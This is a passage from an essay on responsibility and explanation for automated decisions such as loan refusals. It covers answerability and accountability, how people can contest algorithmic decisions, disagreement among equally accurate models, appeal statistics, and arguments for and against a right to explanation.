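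Smith also rejects Shoemaker's distinction between answerability and accountability. In one of his examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations on every anniversary, although she hates them and has dropped hints, and she is quietly disappointed. In another, she discovers that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker says that George is merely answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs. Smith sees the same kind of responsibility in both cases, though the affairs are a much worse failing. If Martha lost her temper over the carnations, that would not change anything about George or what he had done.

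### Answering comes before blame

Even if Smith is right about George, having to answer for something is different from deserving blame for it. In *Strict Responsibility, Moral and Criminal* (2009), Duff calls someone responsible if others can properly call her to answer, and liable if they can go on to blame or convict her. His *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a driver who tells you he has damaged your parked car. You shouldn't blame him straight away, because he may have swerved to avoid a child. But you can expect him to explain, and you can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. If he says he swerved to avoid a snail, you can believe him and still blame him.

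An answer of this kind has the form "Yes, I did, but …". The driver admits that he has something to answer for and then tries to avoid blame, either with a justification (it was right to swerve) or with an excuse (the steering suddenly failed, although he had maintained the car). Similarly, in a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove that the defendant committed the offence before he has anything to answer for. The court can then convict him unless he offers a defence, such as duress.

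Duff adds that people answer for particular things, to particular people, in particular roles. A doctor answers to her patients and colleagues for the treatment she prescribes. If an acquaintance challenges her about a patient, she can tell him that it is none of his business. Her patients, in turn, have no standing to question her about her performance in a choir. On this view, a loan officer plausibly owes an answer to the woman she refused and to her own employer, but not to the woman's curious neighbour. Anyone may read a lender's published explanation, but it does not settle who can demand a justification or from whom.

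Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, defines a morally answerable person as someone whom others can intelligibly ask for her justifying reasons for thinking, feeling or acting as she did. To answer for an action, she has to explain what motivated her and what good she saw in the action. Citing its psychological or neurological causes doesn't count. Kiener contrasts her with an eyewitness, who only gives a detached report of what happened. An attribution or a counterfactual is much more like the eyewitness's report, even when the lender provides it.

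Kiener regards this definition as widely accepted. What he adds is a sufficient condition, under which a person is morally answerable for a harm if she

- caused the harm, and
- already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

He calls this strict moral answerability, because the person doesn't have to be at fault. His main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Every driver has an obligation to guard against accidents, and this driver caused one, so he must answer to the child's family. If they already know he was not at fault, his answer can be short. He might say he did his best and the failure was beyond his control, which also assures them he meant no harm.

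Shoemaker denies that this driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment that he could endorse or revise. In reply, Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on does not go away. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver has failed to prevent a death, and should likewise do the next best thing. If he dismissed the accident as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would add disrespect to the family's loss, and he can avoid this by answering their questions. Kiener offers this as the best account of what the driver owes, not as a knockdown argument.

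It makes a good case that the driver owes the family an answer. It is less clear whether he is answering for the death or for his driving, which did reflect his judgment. The difference could matter to a lender that had tested its model carefully and still refused someone because of a freak error. On Kiener's view, anyone who caused the refusal and had an obligation to guard against such errors must answer for the error itself. On Smith's view, they would have to answer for how they tested and used the model, and the error might just be bad luck. Duff is closer to Kiener. He holds that if Brian burns Hilda's magazine, reasonably thinking it is his own, he doesn't deserve blame but still owes her an apology and an explanation.

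### What a forum adds

A person can owe somebody an answer even if no institution can compel them to give it. Research on public accountability is about such institutions. Under the definition that Bovens (2007) gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain its conduct there and defend it, if the forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and if the actor could face consequences as a result. The actor may be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

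If the forum were a financial regulator, the lender would first hand over its records on refusals and explain why it relies on file entries. The regulator could then ask how often these entries are false and whether refusing people because of them is legitimate. Finally, it could approve the practice or condemn it, perhaps with a fine.

Bovens argues that transparency is not enough for accountability, because an organisation can publish information without any particular forum examining it. He also excludes consultation, such as when a lender invites customers to comment on a planned model, because accountability concerns conduct that has already taken place.

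Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can be rewards.

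Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) apply this research to AI in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*. Governments and other organisations have published many principles calling for AI to be transparent, interpretable and explainable, but the principles are often too abstract to enforce. Williams and colleagues arrange the three terms so that each builds on the last. Transparency means that information about a system is available, and interpretability means that people can understand it. Explainability requires the operator to use that information to give an account to somebody in particular.

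They also distinguish information that an operator "pushes" from information that others "pull". An operator that chooses what to push may leave out what a critic needs. The refused woman, for example, would need to pull the source of the entry in her file, which a standard list of reasons for a refusal might omit.

Williams and colleagues argue that all of these requirements depend on accountability, and that the core of accountability is answerability. A demand for transparency is unlikely to have much practical effect unless someone is accountable for failing to meet it. What accountability requires should also determine what information an operator has to provide. They accept that explanations have some value regardless of accountability, and cite the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's idea that a person, unlike a thing, deserves at least to be consulted about what others do with her.

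Their argument works only if answerability includes consequences. It does in the definition they take from Nissenbaum, which covers informing, justifying and a further step such as punishment or putting things right. The demand for justification determines what information matters, because a lender that has to justify relying on an entry needs to keep evidence of where the entry came from. The prospect of a penalty gives the lender a motive to keep that evidence and hand it over, since without consequences it could ignore the woman even if it owed her a justification.

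### One word, several meanings

Authors who agree on much of the substance use these words differently. Williams and colleagues use "answerability" for everything from informing to punishment. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, from the field of public administration, reserves it for the first step, in which the actor explains and justifies his conduct. Bovens associates it with the next step, when the forum asks questions. In Shoemaker's vocabulary, Martha holds George accountable with a golf club, so accountability needs no forum. Duff mostly says "responsible" where Smith would say "answerable".

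In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a positive quality in officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold them to account. A lender that advertises its "accountable AI" may be claiming the virtue without having submitted to any such mechanism.

Some philosophers, including Zimmerman (2016) in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, reject the popular theory behind these terms, that moral responsibility consists in answerability. But a lender can owe the woman it refused a justification whatever moral responsibility consists in.

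Answerability and accountability are best kept apart. A person is answerable if she owes others a justification, whether or not she has a good one and whether or not anyone can punish her. She is accountable if, in addition, a forum can obtain information, question her and judge her conduct, and she may face consequences. She answers for a decision when she defends or disavows it, and she can be answerable for years without doing either.

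### Four versions of the refusal

Suppose the lender publishes its table and threshold and sends the woman her file. She writes back that the payment entry is wrong. The branch replies that it only passes on scores, the credit department says it bought the model from a supplier, and the supplier says it doesn't make lending decisions. Each encloses the same accurate explanation, so the refusal is fully explained, but nobody has answered for it. Some of these people are probably still answerable, since someone at the lender chose to refuse everyone at or below the threshold without checking disputed entries. But they have not met that obligation, because nothing they sent her gives a reason to think the refusal was right.

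Now suppose the lender uses a large neural network and nobody can say how it arrived at the woman's score. A credit manager takes up the complaint and tells her why the lender uses the network and how often it has been wrong in tests. The manager then compares the file with the bank's records, finds the payment and approves the loan. She has answered for an opaque decision by disavowing it. If the payment had been missing from the bank's records too, she might have defended the refusal, again without knowing how the network calculated the score. Kiener makes the same point about the lorry driver, who can answer to the family without a sophisticated or detailed report of what happened.

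Opacity still limits what the credit manager can defend. If the woman suspects that the network marked her down because of her neighbourhood, the manager can't rule this out by citing the network's overall accuracy. The manager would have to rerun the application with a different address or find other evidence. If she can't find any, she has no defence against that charge, but she is still answerable. On Hubbs's account, she should then disavow the refusal, which in practice would mean deciding the application again without the network.

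Someone can also answer for a decision without facing a sanction. Suppose no court or regulator has any power over the lender, the press isn't interested and the woman can't take her business elsewhere. The credit manager looks into the complaint anyway because she thinks she owes the woman that. She gives her reasons, listens to the objections and changes her mind. Bovens would not call this accountability, since the manager faced no possible consequences. Yet she did more than supply information, because she treated the woman's objections as reasons that could change the decision. The weakness of relying on her conscience is that the next applicant may get a less conscientious manager.

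Real institutions are rarely so powerless. In many countries, ombudsmen, who investigate complaints, have no formal power to impose sanctions, but Bovens notes that they can still be very effective in getting people redress, and that a parliament may put pressure on a minister who ignores them. He avoids the word "sanction" partly so that his definition includes ombudsmen.

The law sometimes imposes a sanction without needing an answer. Under a British drugs law of 1964, the prosecution had to prove that an item was a prohibited drug and that the defendant knew he had the item, but not that he knew it was a drug. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* points out that someone who reasonably believed he was carrying baking powder was still guilty. It also mentions the English offence of being "found drunk in any highway", which a person can commit even if the police carried him there. These are strict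 liability offences, so even an excellent excuse makes no difference to whether the defendant is guilty.

Parliament replaced the drugs law in 1971. The prosecution still had to prove only possession, but the defendant could now defend himself by proving that he neither knew, suspected, nor had reason to suspect that he was carrying a controlled drug. Duff describes this as a move from strict liability to strict responsibility. Under strict responsibility, the defendant has to answer before anyone has shown that he was at fault, and a good answer gets him acquitted.

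A law on lending could take either form. If a lender had to pay £500 for every refusal based on a false entry, however careful it had been, the refused woman would be fairly sure of her money because she wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Lenders would also have a reason to keep better records. But her lender could pay without saying why nobody had checked the entry, and might find this cheaper than checking. If the law instead excused a lender that could prove it had taken reasonable care, she might get nothing. But to avoid paying, the lender would have to set out what it had done to keep its files accurate, and she could dispute whether that was enough.

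## Can an explanation help someone overturn a wrong decision?

The woman who was refused a loan could still get one in two ways. She could accept her score of 50, find out what would raise it, and apply again. Researchers call this recourse. Or she could contest the refusal by showing that the lender was wrong and asking it to reverse the decision.

These need different information. A counterfactual that mentions only her income may help with recourse, but it leaves out the disputed payment. She might spend years looking for better-paid work to compensate for a payment wrongly recorded as missed. Even then, the false entry would keep her score at 70 instead of 90.

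Researchers have paid much more attention to recourse than to contestability. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, think this is mainly because nobody had defined contestability precisely enough to treat it as a technical problem. They also note that decision-makers have little incentive to give people evidence against their decisions.

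### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of repayment for people with her characteristics *x*, such as her income and payment history, and let τ be the lender's threshold. Three decisions can then come apart:

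- The normatively correct decision is to approve her if *y* = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if *p*(*x*) > τ.
- The actual decision is to approve her if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is what the lender has on record.

"Normatively correct" here means only that the decision fits the lender's aim, whether or not that aim is good. Nobody can observe *y* in advance, so the lender has to accept some risk of error, and τ sets how much. An epistemically correct approval can still end in default if the borrower loses her job. The actual decision can also go wrong if the model estimates the probability badly or the record is false.

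From these definitions, Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of complaint. For the refused woman, they would be:

| Level | What she would have to show | Grounds for reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Yes |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true characteristics made repayment likely enough to meet the lender's threshold | Yes |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender's decision would be wrong for some applicant very similar to her | No |
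| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some applicant very similar to her | No |

Using the lender's own standard is practical because most disputes never reach a court. She has to persuade the lender, which can't easily reject a standard it has set for itself. But she can't use this framework to object to the standard, for example by arguing that the threshold is too high.

### An error somewhere nearby

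Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records and looked for odd explanations. One applicant was refused a loan of 1,344 marks, but in the nearest counterfactual, he asked for 1,382 and got the loan. LIME also indicated that asking for more improved his chances. These explanations make the refusal look like a mistake.

Two applicants whose loans differ by only 38 marks should presumably get the same decision, so the model is probably wrong about one of them. But this doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because the mistake may be approving the larger loan, in which case the lender should refuse both.

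In an artificial example from the paper, each applicant has a single characteristic *x* between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. A faulty model estimates this probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, so the lender correctly refuses him. Another at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52, so the lender approves a loan it should have refused. A counterfactual that compares the two applicants exposes a real error, but the error is in the second applicant's favour.

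LIME can establish even less. For an applicant at *x* = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as *x* rises, although the true probability rises. LIME would report this slope correctly, and the applicant could fairly object that it should go up. But the decision about him is still correct, because the model's estimate of 0.8 and the true probability of 0.6 are both above the threshold. The decisions for everyone close to him are also correct.

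Anchors have the same weakness as counterfactuals. In this example, the lender approves everyone between 0.26 and 0.75, so that range is a perfect anchor for an applicant at 0.55. Someone who knows that people below 0.5 shouldn't get loans can tell that the rule is wrong for some of the people it covers, though it is right for this applicant.

These arguments assume that people's expectations are sound, but often they aren't. A lender may have to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. A very high income can also come with irregular cash flow and therefore a lower chance of repayment.

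The German example is extreme. The researchers had let the tree grow without limit, and its predictions were correct for 68% of applicants, while approving everybody would have been correct for 70%, so no sensible lender would use it. But the artificial example shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on that tree. An odd explanation is still some evidence, though weak, because most models make errors somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that it can be a starting point for a complaint.

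### A false entry in the file

The refused woman has a better argument because her complaint is about the record. Freiesleben and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the lender's model is right. If she can prove that her true characteristics differ from those on file, and the model gives a different decision for the true ones, then the lender can deny that the refusal was wrong only by doubting its own model.

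With the payment correctly recorded, she scores 66, above the threshold of 65, so the lender should approve her. To show this, she needs proof that she paid, such as a bank statement, and the score she would have received without the error. A counterfactual explanation can supply the score but not the proof, and only if it is about the payment and not her income.

Her case succeeds by a single point. If the lender approved only applicants who scored above 66, it could correct her file and still refuse her. Real corrections often leave the score unchanged. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2013), a consumer protection agency, reported on a study in which a representative sample of consumers checked their credit reports. One in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute, but only slightly more than one in ten saw their score change. For 5% of the consumers, the errors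 could have raised the price of products such as car loans and insurance.

To overturn a decision based on false data, a person has to find the error. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its system has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank told her that she would have got the mortgage with a ratio below a certain figure, she could work out that hers already was. But errors like this tend to be random, so no one can ensure that the counterfactual she receives will reveal the error. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask applicants to confirm their records. This would help someone in Aisha's position more than any explanation of the model, and the bank could do it before making a decision.

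### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose the lender had trained a second model that was just as accurate overall, and it gave the woman a score of 67. The lender could not defend the refusal by citing its model's accuracy, since the same argument would support approving her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that such conflicts between equally accurate models are especially common near the threshold and disproportionately affect people from minority groups.

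Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose to measure the disagreement about each person with a conflict ratio:

*c* = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of comparably good models, *n*₁ is the number that favour approving her and *n*₀ is the number that favour refusing her. If 40 models out of 100 favour approval, her conflict ratio is 0.4. The highest possible value is 0.5.

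Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a lender picks one of these models at random, the chance that the model gets her case wrong is at least the conflict ratio. Here, 60 models favour refusal and 40 favour approval, so at least 40 of the 100 are wrong whichever decision is correct.

They count this as evidence that can warrant reversal, but the proof supports a weaker claim. It concerns a model picked at random, while the woman wants to know whether her refusal was wrong. If refusing her was correct, the 40 models that would have approved her are wrong, and her lender happened to use one that got her case right. If the lender had approved another applicant despite the same split, there would be an equally strong reason to think that approval was a mistake. A high conflict ratio is therefore a good reason to review a case, but reversing the decision also requires a principle about who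 should get the benefit of the doubt.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, apply such a principle to prisoners in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk assessment tool since 2009. They built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy. All 78 made the same prediction about reoffending for nearly 70% of the people in the test data, and most of the others were close to the threshold. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They call this a "built-in appeal" because prisoners would get the benefit of a successful objection without having to make one.

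Compared with a single scoring model chosen for accuracy, the policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but it raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. A lender that followed the same principle would approve anyone who passed under any of its models, and more of its borrowers would default. The case for leniency is stronger when the decision keeps someone in prison than when it denies them a loan.

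The amount of disagreement also depends on how the lender builds its set of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the cases were equally likely to have either outcome. When they trained every model on the same examples, the models mostly agreed even about those cases. When they trained each model on a random resample of the examples, 200 models were enough to reveal most of the disagreement. A lender that retrained on the same data could therefore report too little disagreement. But Frohnapfel and colleagues counted models as comparable if they were up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, and a lender could reasonably reply that such models are not equally good.

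### Evidence the model never used

A decision that is correct given the facts the model uses can still be wrong given everything people know. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts and a version history of her essay, which they call overruling evidence. A borrower might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, or a hospital letter that explains why she missed a payment.

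Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which holds that beliefs should rest on all available evidence. They prove that additional facts do not, on average, increase the mistakes of a decision-maker who has the best possible predictions.

Real lenders don't have the best possible predictions. If no model includes job contracts, somebody has to judge how much a contract raises the chance of repayment, and the applicant has to argue her case. Applicants will also tend to send only evidence that helps them, so the lender won't see all of it. Even so, a lender that refused to look at the contract would be ignoring something relevant to its own aim. Some mistakes will still be impossible to catch, such as refusing a poor applicant who would have repaid because he was about to win the lottery.

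### Asking the model again

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. This evidence must be strong enough to trigger a review, but need not be strong enough to overturn the decision. They ask whether counterfactuals can provide such evidence when a decision is discriminatory, when the data is wrong (as in Aisha's case), or when a generally accurate model fails for a particular person.

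Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs. The hiring algorithm used personality tests, and a lawsuit argued that it led employers to reject people with certain mental health conditions. Learning that better test results would have got him an interview would help Behm challenge the rejection as discriminatory, but he would also have to show that his condition had lowered his results and was irrelevant to the work. By contrast, an applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white may need no further evidence.

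This is compatible with Freiesleben and colleagues' claim that counterfactuals can't justify reversing a decision, because they deliberately set discrimination aside and ask only whether the decision-maker's beliefs about a person were well founded. A counterfactual about race can show that a rejection was wrong without anyone having to work out how well the applicant would have done the job. Counterfactuals about income or loan size can't do that, because lenders may normally consider those facts.

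A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine that a hospital's model classes Yaojun as at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with thalassemia tend to have too much iron. He can see from the counterfactual which pattern the model relied on, but he has to know a fair amount of medicine to recognize that his diagnosis means it doesn't apply to him. Freiesleben and colleagues would call the diagnosis overruling evidence.

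Many counterfactuals are true at once, so an organisation can pick those that suit it. Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call this explanation hacking. A counterfactual that shows someone what to change to get a different decision will rarely also be evidence of discrimination, which usually concerns characteristics people can't change. Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. For example, a woman who isn't white might still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. With five such characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

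Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose the counterfactuals themselves and put a limited number of queries to the model. The refused woman would need to ask only what she would have scored without the missed payment. For harder cases, they suggest case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, who could have told Behm to ask about the personality test. Freiesleben and colleagues independently recommend much the same thing, which they call "what-if" access.

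Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the parties can cooperate, because a lender wants to lend to people who will repay and so should welcome evidence that it has refused one of them. Huang and Grote assume that the parties are adversaries, because an organisation that admits an error may lose trust or face legal claims. A dispute over a false entry fits the first assumption better, at least if checking the entry costs less than the lender would earn from the loan. Discrimination fits the second better, and a person who suspects it has good reason not to rely on explanations that the organisation has selected.

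### What contesting costs

People who learn how a model responds to changes can manipulate it. Huang and Grote worry that this would mostly benefit those who are already well off, because they can more easily change what the model measures. In credit reporting, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that some businesses try to boost people's scores by disputing accurate information. The risk of manipulation is a reason to require proof before changing a credit file, but not a reason to withhold the file from the person it describes.

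Queries can also reveal trade secrets or other people's data, since someone with enough answers may be able to reconstruct the model. The lender that refused the woman has only four kinds of applicant, so four queries would reveal its whole table. Each answer reveals much less about a model with hundreds of inputs, and limiting the number of queries protects it further. But a limit also makes people more likely to miss the evidence they need.

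Case workers and sets of comparison models cost money, and critics object that nobody demands this much from human decision-makers. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that if an organisation can't afford to let people contest its decisions, automating them may be questionable. This argument is more convincing for mortgages than for minor decisions, where a review could cost more than what is at stake.

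Even a generous system leaves much of the work of challenging a decision to the person affected. Huang and Grote point out that developers and organisations have to show that a model is reliable overall, while the individual has to detect an error in her own case. She must do this with less information than the organisation has, and often just after losing a job or a loan.

### How often people appeal, and how often they win

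Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, where insurers often require approval before they pay for treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), private insurers in the Medicare programme, which mainly covers older people, fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, or roughly nine for every hundred denials.

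The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than 80%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, adds that some of the original requests may have lacked the required documents. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't separate automated denials from human ones.

Who hears the appeal may also matter. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare plans, 47% in Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two groups. A government watchdog has suggested that this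 encourages Medicare insurers to examine appeals more carefully. The three groups differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions by eight large social media platforms in Europe and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically. Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent settlement bodies heard far fewer cases, just over 1,800 in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

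None of these figures separate people who received a good explanation from those who didn't, so we can't tell from them whether explanations help people win. But they show that large organisations reverse many decisions when someone asks them to. The low rate of appeals in health insurance also suggests that some wrong denials stand because nobody contests them.

The closest evidence on disputed payments is about credit reports. In the FTC study, four out of five people who filed disputes got some change to their report, though the researchers had encouraged them to use the dispute process. *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, describes a much less responsive system, in which credit bureaus consistently accept whatever the company that supplied the information replies, even when the consumer has a court judgment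 in her favour.

Complaint outcomes can also change for reasons other than the evidence. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, analysed federal complaint data up to February 2026 and found that by October 2025 the credit bureau TransUnion was resolving complaints in the customer's favour about half as often as before. It linked the fall to the weakening of the CFPB. Some of the fall may reflect how bureaus record their responses, since the CFPB says they have not done this uniformly. If the refused woman's lender gets its payment records from a bureau like this, her bank statement may persuade the lender to approve the loan but not persuade the bureau to remove the false entry.

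## Does understanding a decision let a person argue about whether it was right?

In another version of the refused woman's case, the entry in her file is correct because she did miss the payment while she was in hospital. The lender has shown her the whole scoring table, so she knows that a clean file would have raised her score from 50 to 66 and got her the loan. She has no error to report, but she asks why a payment she missed in hospital should count against her.

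She might mean that the missed payment is poor evidence. The lender wants to know whether she will repay, and a month in hospital may reveal less about that than a month of carelessness. In that case she is asking the lender to apply its own standard better, and a hospital letter could help her. But the lender might find that borrowers who missed a payment in hospital later defaulted as often as others who missed one, perhaps because illness had reduced their earnings. The refusal would then fit the lender's aim. She could still object that lenders shouldn't penalize people for having been ill, and the lender might reply that its other customers would have to cover the losses. They would disagree about what should count, and a more detailed explanation of her score would not settle that.

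### What the argument requires

A normative dialogue is an exchange in which people demand, give, challenge and revise justifications. To have one with her lender, the woman needs five things:

| What she needs | In her case | Does an explanation of her score supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the grounds | She knows that the missed payment counted | Yes, if it is faithful |
| Standing to demand a justification | The lender refused her, so it owes her an answer | No |
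| Shared standards | She and the lender agree on some principles of fair lending | No, though it can reveal where they disagree |
| Someone who can give normative reasons | A credit manager can say why missed payments should count | No |
| Someone whom her reasons can move | The manager can change the decision, or the rule | No |

The woman and the manager don't have to share many standards to argue about the decision. The lender presumably wouldn't refuse people for their race even if race predicted default, so it already accepts that a fact's predictive value isn't enough to justify using it. The woman can start from there. The manager might reply that illness is different, because people who lose earnings find it harder to repay. She could answer that she is back at work on full pay and offer her payslips. Each has now given a reason the other has to address, and the manager has grounds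 for approving the loan or changing how the lender treats missed payments. If the manager had seen nothing wrong with using race, the woman would have needed a different starting point.

She also has to reach someone who is able and allowed to change the decision. A call-centre worker might agree with everything she says but have no power to act on it, while a manager with the power might have orders never to depart from the score. In either case she can state her objection, but the decision will stand even if she is right.

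Even the knowledge an explanation supplies may be incomplete. In an example from Taylor, a bank rejects a mortgage application because the applicant lacks a long-term loan history. The bank may count loan history because it shows how responsibly someone uses credit, or only because it tends to accompany wealth. The second reason is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality, but both could affect the score in exactly the same way. An attribution or a counterfactual would identify loan history in either case, so the applicant would still not know why the bank counts it.

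### The case for a right to explanation

The strongest philosophical case for a right to explanation includes a right to know why a fact counts toward a decision. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes a secret and complicated model that Washington, D.C. introduced to identify poorly performing teachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of the model's outputs, and they could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could defend judging teachers by a measure it couldn't explain.

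Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only tolerable burdens. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, Vredenburgh's term for the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within a system of rules. People who have this ability can influence the rules, plan their lives to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. It matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and where others have authority over them. Without it, people are like Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who can't obey the rules or contest the verdict because he never learns what he is charged with.

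Different parts of this interest call for different information. To plan, the refused woman needs to know the lender's rules and what generally makes borrowers more likely to repay. To challenge the rules or how the lender applies them, she needs to know the main normative reasons for them. Vredenburgh compares this with how American agencies consult the public. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to stop requiring internet providers to treat all data equally. A citizen asked only whether providers should treat data equally might not know which considerations mattered. If she knows the agency's reasons, she can weigh them against her own interests and values.

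People can sometimes challenge a decision with only evidence that something is wrong, but many may not know how. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, never received an explanation. He heard from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and that was enough for a discrimination complaint. But his father, a retired lawyer, filed the complaint, and Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have known to do it. Similarly, an applicant may learn that an employer rejected her because of her credit score without knowing that employers use such scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that there is little reason to think they are one.

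The hospital case supports this. If the lender tells the woman only that missed payments count, she has to guess why, so she doesn't know which argument to make. If the lender adds that people who miss payments tend to manage money badly, she can reply that she missed hers because she was in hospital. If it instead counts missed payments because they predict default whatever the cause, that reply fails and she has to argue about fairness.

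A general description of the lender's rule is often enough to satisfy Vredenburgh's right, which does not require the lender to trace how its model calculated an applicant's score. An Australian government program identified supposed welfare debts by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly throughout the year. Seasonal workers therefore appeared to have earned too much during fortnights in which they had earned little or nothing. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without finding out how the program had handled their own cases.

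The main difficulty is cost. A simple explanation may be too inaccurate to help, an accurate one may be too complicated to understand, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes giving people general descriptions of the rules and free help from experts. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing. An expert who sees many such cases can also notice patterns that no individual claimant could.

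This solution works better for the Australian program, whose rule was simple, than for a large neural network. Vredenburgh suggests describing a network by fitting a simpler model to it, but such a description can be wrong about the person who relies on it. An expert who has only the same approximation can't correct the error. Vredenburgh accepts part of this objection. When an institution distributes serious harms, or things people are entitled to, the right would rule out opaque methods that leave people unable to learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits such as jobs, rougher explanations may be enough, provided they leave all the candidates equally well informed.

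Another argument, from agency, is that people can make their own decisions only if they know the relevant facts. If someone is responsible for providing those facts about a serious matter and withholds them, he interferes with a person's ability to act on her own reasons, much as he would by lying to her. A patient deciding whether to have surgery therefore has a claim to know why her doctor recommends it, and she has the same claim if the recommendation came from a model.

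This argument is most convincing when the person still has a choice. The patient can still refuse surgery. The woman's lender has already refused her, so she can only decide whether to appeal, apply again or try another lender. Respect for her agency requires the lender to tell her enough to make that choice. The claim that the lender must also defend the refusal to her and listen to her reply goes further.

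### Objections to the right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They reject a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and even a right to a higher-level explanation, which is roughly the kind Vredenburgh defends. According to a summary by MINT (2025), a research group both are affiliated with, they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

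The charge of poor targeting is partly right in the hospital case. The woman wants the lender to reconsider, and a right to a hearing would bring her closer to that than a right to more information. Vredenburgh partly agrees, noting that someone who learns why the state denied her benefits can't overturn the denial without an appeals process. But Vredenburgh adds that an appeals process doesn't help people who don't know whether they should appeal. It is therefore better to have both rights, and the objection applies mainly to introducing a right to explanation alone.

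Taylor raises three problems. With a complicated model, it may be impossible to find out what made the difference to a decision. Even when it is possible, people often want reasons, and asking an automated system for its reasons may be as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on you. Finally, a right to explanation would require companies to reveal far more about their decisions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers or actuaries.

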